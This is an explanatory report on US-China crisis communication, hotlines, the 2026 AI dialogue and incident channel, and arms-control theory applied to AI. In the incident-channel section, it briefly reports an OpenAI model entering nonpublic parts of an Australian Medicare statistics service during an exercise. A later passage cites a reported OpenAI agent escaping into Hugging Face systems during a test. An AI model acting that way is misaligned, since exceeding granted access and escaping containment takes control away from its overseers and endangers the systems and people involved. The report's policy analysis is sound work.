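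Each government could also give the same public information to its own AI mediator, and the two governments could then compare the proposals. If systems built by rivals independently produce similar terms, both governments have some reason to take those terms seriously, though less if the models were trained on much the same text. IFIT also recommends comparing answers from several models, though mainly to encourage users to think critically.

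### What could a mediator add between great powers?

The United States and China can already talk directly, and no outsider can force either to accept a deal. An AI mediator would therefore have to offer something their own diplomats cannot.

An AI mediator could propose a compromise that comes from neither side. If one government offers the terms itself, the other may take this as weakness and push it to accept less. If a mediator suggests the same terms, both can discuss them without having conceded anything. Leaders may also find it easier to defend an outsider's compromise at home. Human mediators from a respected neutral country can also do this, and probably carry more authority than software.

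An AI mediator could also look for agreement without revealing concessions that only one government would make. Each government could privately mark which of several hundred possible measures it would accept, and the system would disclose only those that both had marked. A government could therefore accept a measure without being embarrassed if its rival refused it, and could not discover its rival's concessions by rejecting everything. This requires little judgment from the AI and works best for measures with modest stakes, such as giving notice of certain military exercises. On larger questions, governments would still have reason to reject measures they find acceptable in the hope of getting better terms.

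Great powers do sometimes use intermediaries even though they can speak directly. CSIS points to Saudi Arabia's role in the 2025 talks between the United States and Russia over Ukraine. But Saudi Arabia could offer a venue, its leaders' attention and relations it had built with both sides over years. Demand for neutral international mediators may also be falling. Sara Hellmüller of the Geneva Graduate Institute described a shift toward talks between two governments or small groups, outside multilateral institutions (Geneva Graduate Institute, *Sara Hellmüller Speaks at Doha Launch of World Mediation Report 2026*, 2026).

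A mediator with no power of its own would help least with the commitment problem behind preventive war, because it cannot assure the weaker side that the stronger side will keep its word.

Private preparation with AI requires much less of rival governments. Each could use its own AI, on its own secure computers, to study the other's past statements, test possible offers and challenge its own assumptions before its diplomats met. Neither would have to trust a shared system or wait for the other to adopt one. Bergen and Kraus's results suggest that such a tool should disagree with its users more than AI models tend to, since an official who hears only agreement may arrive at the talks less willing to compromise.

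## What have hotlines and diplomatic talks achieved?

Governments used direct talks to manage crises long before AI negotiators existed, and the best-known successes come from the Cold War. The United States and China have set up many of the same arrangements with poorer results, and in 2026 they agreed to create another one for AI.

### A written line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he used Radio Moscow to announce that the missiles would leave Cuba, partly because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic message.

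In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, machines that type out incoming text, rather than the red telephone people often picture. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup. Each government wrote in its own language and the other translated. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that text gave both sides time to read a message carefully before responding.

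The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it and assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to make a threat, warning that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

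Unlike many diplomatic messages, Johnson's reassurance was easy to check. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, so Moscow would soon have discovered a lie about where the aircraft were going. A hotline can overcome the problem of bluffing when it carries claims that the other side can quickly verify.

Leaders also used the line during the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Freeman and McFarland count dozens of uses and credit such channels with a critical part in preventing escalation. They quote Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, who in 1983 called the link "invaluable in major crises." Weinberger was proposing improvements to it at the time, so he had a reason to praise it. Leaders did not always choose the hotline. In October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned through his ambassador that Moscow might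 send troops to the Middle East, and the United States put its forces on higher alert.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

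The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It told captains how to behave when they met:

- Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships had to signal their intentions, for example when they were about to launch aircraft.
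- Each side had to give advance warning of activities that would endanger shipping.
- The navies would report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

The agreement set no minimum distance in meters and did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could go. Neither navy had to give up a military advantage, which made the terms much easier to accept than those of a treaty that limits arms. Naval officers did much of the negotiating and ran the annual meetings, which continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. Captains therefore knew that the other navy could report their conduct to their superiors.

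The US Navy reported fewer serious incidents in the years after the agreement, but it could not settle a dispute over where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim that the warships had a right to pass through Soviet waters.

### How much of this was fear of nuclear war?

It is hard to tell from the absence of nuclear war whether the hotline or leaders' caution mattered more. Leaders who feared nuclear war had reason to be careful even without a hotline, and careful leaders are also the most likely to use one. Suppose the Cold War had 12 serious crises after 1963, and the hotline cut the chance of nuclear war in each from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of getting through all 12 without a nuclear war would have been 78 percent without the hotline and 89 percent with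 it, so a peaceful outcome would have been likely either way.

The *Liberty* message is better evidence, because the hotline made a particular misunderstanding less likely. But we don't know how the Soviet Union would have reacted without the message, or whether an ambassador could have delivered the same explanation in time.

The 1972 naval agreement is easier to assess, because ships met far more often than presidents faced crises. Fear of nuclear war alone had not made captains careful, since both governments already feared it in the 1960s and their ships still collided. But the two countries also signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons that same week, and friendlier relations might have reduced harassment at sea without the naval agreement. The agreement probably made encounters at sea safer, but it's unclear how much having fewer collisions reduced the risk of nuclear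 war.

### Why Beijing often does not answer

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on one between their defense ministries in 2008 and added a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. They also agreed in 1998 to consult regularly on safety at sea, and in 2014 they reached nonbinding understandings on military encounters and on notifying each other of major military activities. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when American officials tried to make contact in a crisis.

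| Year | Crisis | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The vessel acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
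| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refuses Austin's call |

The table is incomplete, and Freeman and McFarland acknowledge a few other successes, but it does show that states cannot always rely on the lines they have. In 2023 American officials thought the defense ministries' line was meant for incidents like the balloon, but the Chinese defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

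The same cases also weaken the claim that hotlines are essential, because none of them led to war. In 2001 the United States and China ended their standoff after 11 days with a carefully worded letter from the American ambassador. But none of the six crises was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, so they don't show that silence would be safe in a more dangerous crisis.

Beijing stays silent because Chinese leaders think hotlines and codes of conduct legitimize American military operations near China and make them less risky for the United States, while Beijing wants those operations to stop. Freeman and McFarland describe this as seeing such measures as "seatbelts for speeders".

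The argument holds if a crisis line changes American behavior enough. Suppose American forces make 1,000 patrols a year near China, and a crisis line halves the chance that any one patrol leads to fighting. If the line also makes commanders confident enough to order 2,000 patrols, the yearly risk is unchanged. But Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence that the number of American patrols depends on whether a crisis line is working, and the patrols continued in years when Beijing refused calls.

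Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Explaining their actions early might lose this advantage, so they can choose silence to keep information private. The imbalance of power adds to their reluctance to communicate. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, over reassurance.

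In the Chinese government, officials below the top leadership may not talk to a foreign government in a crisis until their superiors have settled on a response, which can take days. An official who picked up the phone before then could be accused of being under foreign influence.

The success in 2020 fits this account. China's military leaders seem to have believed an American attack was possible, so they wanted to hear from Milley. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing was angry at something the United States had openly done, and had little to gain from an explanation. If AI made China fear a sudden attack, Beijing might therefore answer more readily than its general record suggests.

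China has been more willing to negotiate hotlines than to use them. Talks on the 1998 presidential hotline began after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, and China and the United States created a working group on crisis communications in 2020, when relations were very poor. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values these negotiations as a way to repair relations, not because it expects to need to talk quickly in the next crisis. China's agreement to a new hotline is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials will use it.

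### A line that does not need an immediate answer

One proposed remedy is to go back to text. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, who suggests a hotline that can confirm receipt of a message without sending a reply. A Chinese officer could then show that a warning had arrived without saying anything the leadership had not approved. Ruhl also expects that a text-only system would be easier to protect from damage in a war.

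Text messages would help most when Chinese officials want to respond but lack the authority. Confirmation that a message has arrived is useful even without a reply, because the sender then knows that a broken line isn't the reason for the silence. Text would help much less if Chinese leaders wanted to keep Washington guessing. Beijing could also withhold confirmation, or see even that as a concession.

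Text messages over a hotline would also be too slow for the flash war that Brundage fears. They could help leaders stop the fighting after the first exchange, or explain a malfunction before it started a fight. To prevent the first exchange, states would have to agree in advance on limits to what automated weapons may do.

Freeman and McFarland also suggest quieter channels that neither government would have much reason to cancel in protest. In the 1950s, American and Chinese officials held regular talks even though their governments did not recognize each other. The meetings may have been little more than shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland report that the talks are credited with lowering the risk of conflict at several decisive moments. They also want the United States to appoint a nonpartisan official to stay in contact with Beijing from one administration to the next.

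### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. They went badly, partly because the two delegations had different aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risks from AI, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

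In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first understanding of its kind between the two countries, but American policy already required human control, and neither president had shown any wish to give it up. The statement did not define human control or include a way for either side to check it. Under its terms, for example, a president could rely heavily on an AI system's advice while still formally making the decision.

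When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This time, the officials already negotiating on trade oversaw the talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead for the United States, and that the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier AI model". The two sides met in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

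Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from the White House and China's State Council.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
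| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary one. The difference is probably stylistic, but officials using a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings would need to be sure that both terms cover the same systems.

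The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). This may matter as much as the AI channel for reducing the danger of war, since the armed forces would be the first to deal with a collision between drones. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

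### Did the November round take place?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said nine days earlier that their meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is less clear whether officials held a separate session. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date for one. By early December, neither appears to have published results from such a session. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange.

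Only the American side has described the main result. Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both governments accept that description, the agreement is much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

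Its scope is uncertain, though. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military actions. An air defense system that shoots down missiles without waiting for a person might break a promise about the first but not one about the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a commander deliberates carefully or that someone takes a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

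The Chinese account is more general. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention any agreement on military decisions. China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and the plan might later include AI.

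### An alert channel without rules for alerts

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks, but its most important details have not been made public. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private.

The threshold for sending an alert is hard to set. If it is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they start to ignore them, and if it is too high, a warning may come too late. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It's unclear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese health agency would be serious enough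 for an alert. The American government would also have to learn about it from the company before it could warn China.

Even with a clear threshold, governments would have a reason to hide some incidents. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese government network. If China discovers the agent by itself, it may mistake the intrusion for an attack, and the average harm to the United States is 10 units. A prompt alert reduces that harm to 2 units but also reveals something about American technology, which adds 5 units. Reporting therefore does 7 units of harm for certain, while silence does 10 units multiplied by the chance of discovery. The United States does better by reporting only if it thinks that chance is above 70 percent.

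So governments are most likely to report incidents that the other side would notice anyway. The channel would still be useful, because those are also the incidents that could set off a crisis. It would be much less useful for a dangerous malfunction inside a secret laboratory. Limiting what an alert must contain could help. If a government had to give only the time, the target and a way to stop the agent, and the alert therefore revealed technology worth 1 instead of 5, the United States would report whenever it put the chance of discovery above 30 percent.

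The third gap is the lack of a shared idea of how to respond to an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without one, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert alone may not prevent this mistake, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The alert would be more believable if the sender helped to stop the intrusion, just as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was more believable because Soviet ships could watch the planes. The two governments could agree in advance, for example, that the sender must supply a shutdown code or that the recipient will wait a set time before retaliating.

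### What are the talks for?

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though EconoTimes reports that he thinks distrust could slow even that. Bessent's stated agenda is similar. The two countries would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. Sharing a better safety test benefits both countries if it helps prevent a disaster that would hurt them both, and neither has to slow its AI development to do so. But some tests also reveal how to cause harm, so the countries could not safely share everything they know.

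Xi has asked for more cooperation, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The US government has ruled out much of this. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, and Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue must not drift "toward global governance". Trump has also been reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

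Chow reports that some former US officials support the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help persuade American skeptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators have described the talks as a sign that Washington fears losing the race, and they expect it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks.

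Those suspicions have some basis in what the two governments do outside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, also said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the major disputes that remained. According to Brookings, the two governments need to address how the dialogue relates to chip controls, among other questions, if the talks are to make progress.

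Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless each government's policies match its stated aims. It also criticizes China for not publishing its own clear agenda, which leaves Washington to propose most of the topics. The center still thinks contact has become more important, citing reports that during a test, an OpenAI agent escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

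Nothing announced so far involves either country developing AI more slowly. Talks alone might slow the race if both governments already wanted restraint, but the new chip restrictions and the rhetoric about supremacy make it hard to believe that they do. A more realistic purpose for talks is to keep an accident from turning into a confrontation.

### Experts inside and outside the room

The Incidents at Sea Agreement benefited from having naval officers on both sides of the negotiations, because they knew what a dangerous maneuver looked like and could write rules that a captain would understand. Only one delegation came to the 2024 Geneva talks ready for a technical discussion. Two cases are not enough to prove that experts made the difference, particularly because the navies had a narrower problem and both wanted to solve it.

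Officials who normally negotiate about tariffs reached the September 2026 agreement on a dialogue and a channel within months. Leaders who want an agreement may not need many engineers to announce one, but somebody has to turn the announcement into procedures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response. The problem is worse in the United States, where many agencies change leaders with each administration.

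Experts can also hold talks without their governments. Diplomats call these unofficial talks Track 2 and official negotiations Track 1. Track 2 participants are often retired officials or academics, who can test an idea without committing anyone to it and can keep meeting when governments have stopped speaking. Retired American and Chinese generals and admirals meet in one such forum, formerly called the Sanya Dialogue.

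Freeman and McFarland report that in 2020 unofficial channels carried China's fears of an American attack to the US defense establishment, and they give these contacts part of the credit for Washington's success in reassuring Beijing. The unofficial participants supplied information that the official line had not, and Milley had the authority to respond to it. This account of how the two channels worked together is plausible, although it rests on a single case. Freeman and McFarland also have some stake in the argument, because they used to work at the US Institute of Peace, one of the institutions whose decline they regret.

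Unofficial dialogues on AI began well before the official ones. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have brought American and Chinese experts together on AI and security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gathered leading scientists from China and the West since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, these scientists proposed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or help build weapons of mass destruction, among other red lines.

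It is hard to tell how much these meetings have influenced governments. Experts discussed AI and nuclear command before Biden and Xi took up the subject, but the presidents' advisers could have reached the same idea on their own. The gaps in the incident channel are a more practical problem for experts to work on. A group of American and Chinese engineers could write 20 imaginary incidents, decide separately which deserve an alert, and compare their answers. They would need no secret information, and their disagreements would show officials which cases to settle before a real one occurred.

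## When do rivals agree to arms control, and does it work?

Unlike a hotline, arms control limits what each side can build, so it could slow an AI race as well as prevent accidents. But governments seldom agree to it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

### Proof that does not help the enemy

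Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arming is expensive, so rivals should be able to agree on the outcome it would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections that prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit. For example, a team that checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but this leaves out that a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

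In their model, state B could arm and state A watches it. A deal must give A a good enough chance of catching B cheating to deter B from trying. It must also not reveal so much that A would rather attack B, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Suppose B gains 30 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if A catches it. B is then worse off cheating, on average, if the chance of detection is above 60 percent. A's spies and satellites would catch B only 20 percent of the time, so the two sides need inspections. Keeping the deal would be worth 20 more to A than breaking it if A learned nothing from inspections. But each additional 10 percentage points of detection reveals secrets worth 4 to A in a war or an arms race, so A keeps the deal only while the chance of detection is at or below 70 percent. Both sides therefore keep the deal if inspections raise the chance of detection to between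 60 and 70 percent.

If the secrets were worth 6 instead of 4, A would break the deal once detection passed about 53 percent, and no level of inspection would work. If better satellites raised A's unaided detection to 65 percent, the two sides could make a deal without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman expect deals to be hardest when a state can arm quickly, when cheating would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the banned weapon resembles civilian goods. What else a state keeps in the same place as the weapon also matters. Inspectors would visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing nuclear material, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs.

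In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A would see a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. The enormous prize in an AI race would therefore not rule out an agreement by itself. This reasoning is weaker if the agreement makes A slower to respond. For example, a country that had paused its own AI projects might need months to restart them.

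### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden so much in the past that American intelligence could not confirm the change from outside. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the Special Security Office, which protected him and also concealed weapons programs. Meanwhile the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies on earlier inspection teams.

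Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. The recordings are strong evidence of why Saddam resisted. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is less certain, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a US government that also wanted to remove Saddam.

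Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were, a state the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

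Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. But satellites could not track intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

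From 1986 the United States proposed narrower inspections that gave access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than it protected the country. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

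This is the best evidence for the theory, because the same two rivals failed to agree on one set of inspections and then accepted another for the same type of missile. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so the inspection plan was not the only change. Arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arises in very costly rivalries, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

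### Do treaties change what states do?

States that comply with a treaty may only be doing what they would have done without it. Suppose 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons sign a treaty against them, while 10 countries that want them refuse. All 90 members would comply even if the treaty had no effect.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear powers could soon rise sharply. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty may be part of the reason, but its effect is hard to measure because many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

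In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from its members' existing preferences. They estimated each country's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing members with nonmembers. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment makes the result more convincing, but a government's general attitude to treaties may reveal little about whether it privately wants a bomb.

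The civilian technology that countries receive in return for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may undermine the treaty's purpose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) cites evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. But one of the studies it cites also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

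Agreements on conventional forces in Europe have a mixed record. The treaties that demilitarized Svalbard in 1920 and the Åland Islands in 1921 are still in force, but the naval treaties broke down in the 1930s, and the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces across Europe have since collapsed. Keeping weapons out of particular places may work better than limiting whole armed forces, but the demilitarization treaties may also have lasted because governments chose places they had little wish to fight over. Outside monitors do not guarantee success. UN peacekeepers have maintained a buffer zone in Cyprus for decades, while international monitors in eastern Ukraine could not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

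In her book, Vaynman finds that states turn to arms control when they are uncertain about a rival's intentions, especially after political upheaval in the rival country. This uncertainty makes inspections worthwhile, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign, while one that is fairly sure its rival will comply doesn't need inspections. Vaynman doesn't try to settle whether arms control has benefits.

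Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival is honest and −20 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 4 but expose secrets, which loses the state another 2. Having no deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 | Deal without inspections |
| 50% | −5 | 1 | Deal with inspections |
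| 90% | −17 | −4.6 | No deal |

The INF Treaty fits this pattern. In 1987 American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noticed months earlier that President Ronald Reagan was losing support at home.

Vaynman's account also suggests that compliance is better evidence of a treaty's effect when enemies have accepted intrusive inspections, because they were unlikely to hold back without a treaty. States that already trust each other may put their existing restraint in writing when they become less sure of it, so their later compliance proves little about whether the treaty had an effect.

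### The case against arms control

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, Dodge (2026) argues that most of the ideas behind American arms control are wrong and have harmed US security. Dodge contends that Washington keeps the letter and spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient and use negotiations to hold back the American weapons that worry them most.

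Dodge argues that negotiating does not improve relations between enemies. Keith Payne, who wrote the paper's foreword, thinks agreements become possible once hostility has eased. Dodge also argues that American restraint does not lead other countries to follow. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and delayed new weapons, but China later began a major nuclear buildup. After the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, the Soviet Union greatly increased its nuclear warheads, contrary to American expectations. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, Russia signed a new agreement to reduce offensive weapons.

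The 1972 example is weaker than it looks. The agreement on offensive weapons signed alongside the missile-defense treaty capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both superpowers then put more warheads on each missile. This is a reason to choose limits carefully rather than avoid them. Dodge's complaint that adversaries seek an advantage also applies to the United States. As John Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States and Britain used the naval treaties to hold Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength.

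Defenders of arms control can also point to results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that good agreements make rivals more predictable and help them avoid expensive buildups. Stafford and Trager note that US and Soviet arsenals grew almost continuously until the late 1980s. Each side then cut its deployed strategic weapons to about 6,000, the limit set by a treaty signed in 1991. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, so the cuts also fit Payne's argument.

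Coe and Vaynman respond more directly to the charge that hostile states cheat. They argue that if monitoring is good enough, neither side has to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether one of them has aggressive aims. But this holds only if states act on the violations they catch. Payne says US officials are often reluctant to do so because they want to protect the agreement. If that is right, better inspections alone would not deter cheating.

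### What remains of the US-Russian limits

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation while Joe Biden was US president.

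In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired without an American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Less than a week later, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, Fox News). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, also mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

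Each country can partly check such promises. It can count missile silos, bombers and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check under New START. A country could therefore exceed the old warhead limit without building new missiles.

Trump wants a new nuclear treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of early December 2026, no binding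 treaty limits the size of the American or Russian strategic arsenal.

China's position on warheads may also be relevant to AI. A country that is behind in a race may see a limit as a way to keep it behind, while the leader may see equal limits as giving up its advantage.

### What carries over to AI

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests comparing AI with the weapons that states have tried to limit before.

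| What an agreement would limit | Can a rival watch it from outside? | Does it resemble civilian goods? | What else might inspectors see? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships between the wars | Yes | No | Nothing, as no inspections were needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Aircraft between the wars | Only in part | Yes | Weak defenses and low stocks | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Not reliably | No | Designs of other missiles | Treaty with narrow inspections |
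| Advanced AI | Large data centers, but not what they are doing | Yes, often the same model serves both uses | Model designs, military projects and customers' data | No treaty so far |

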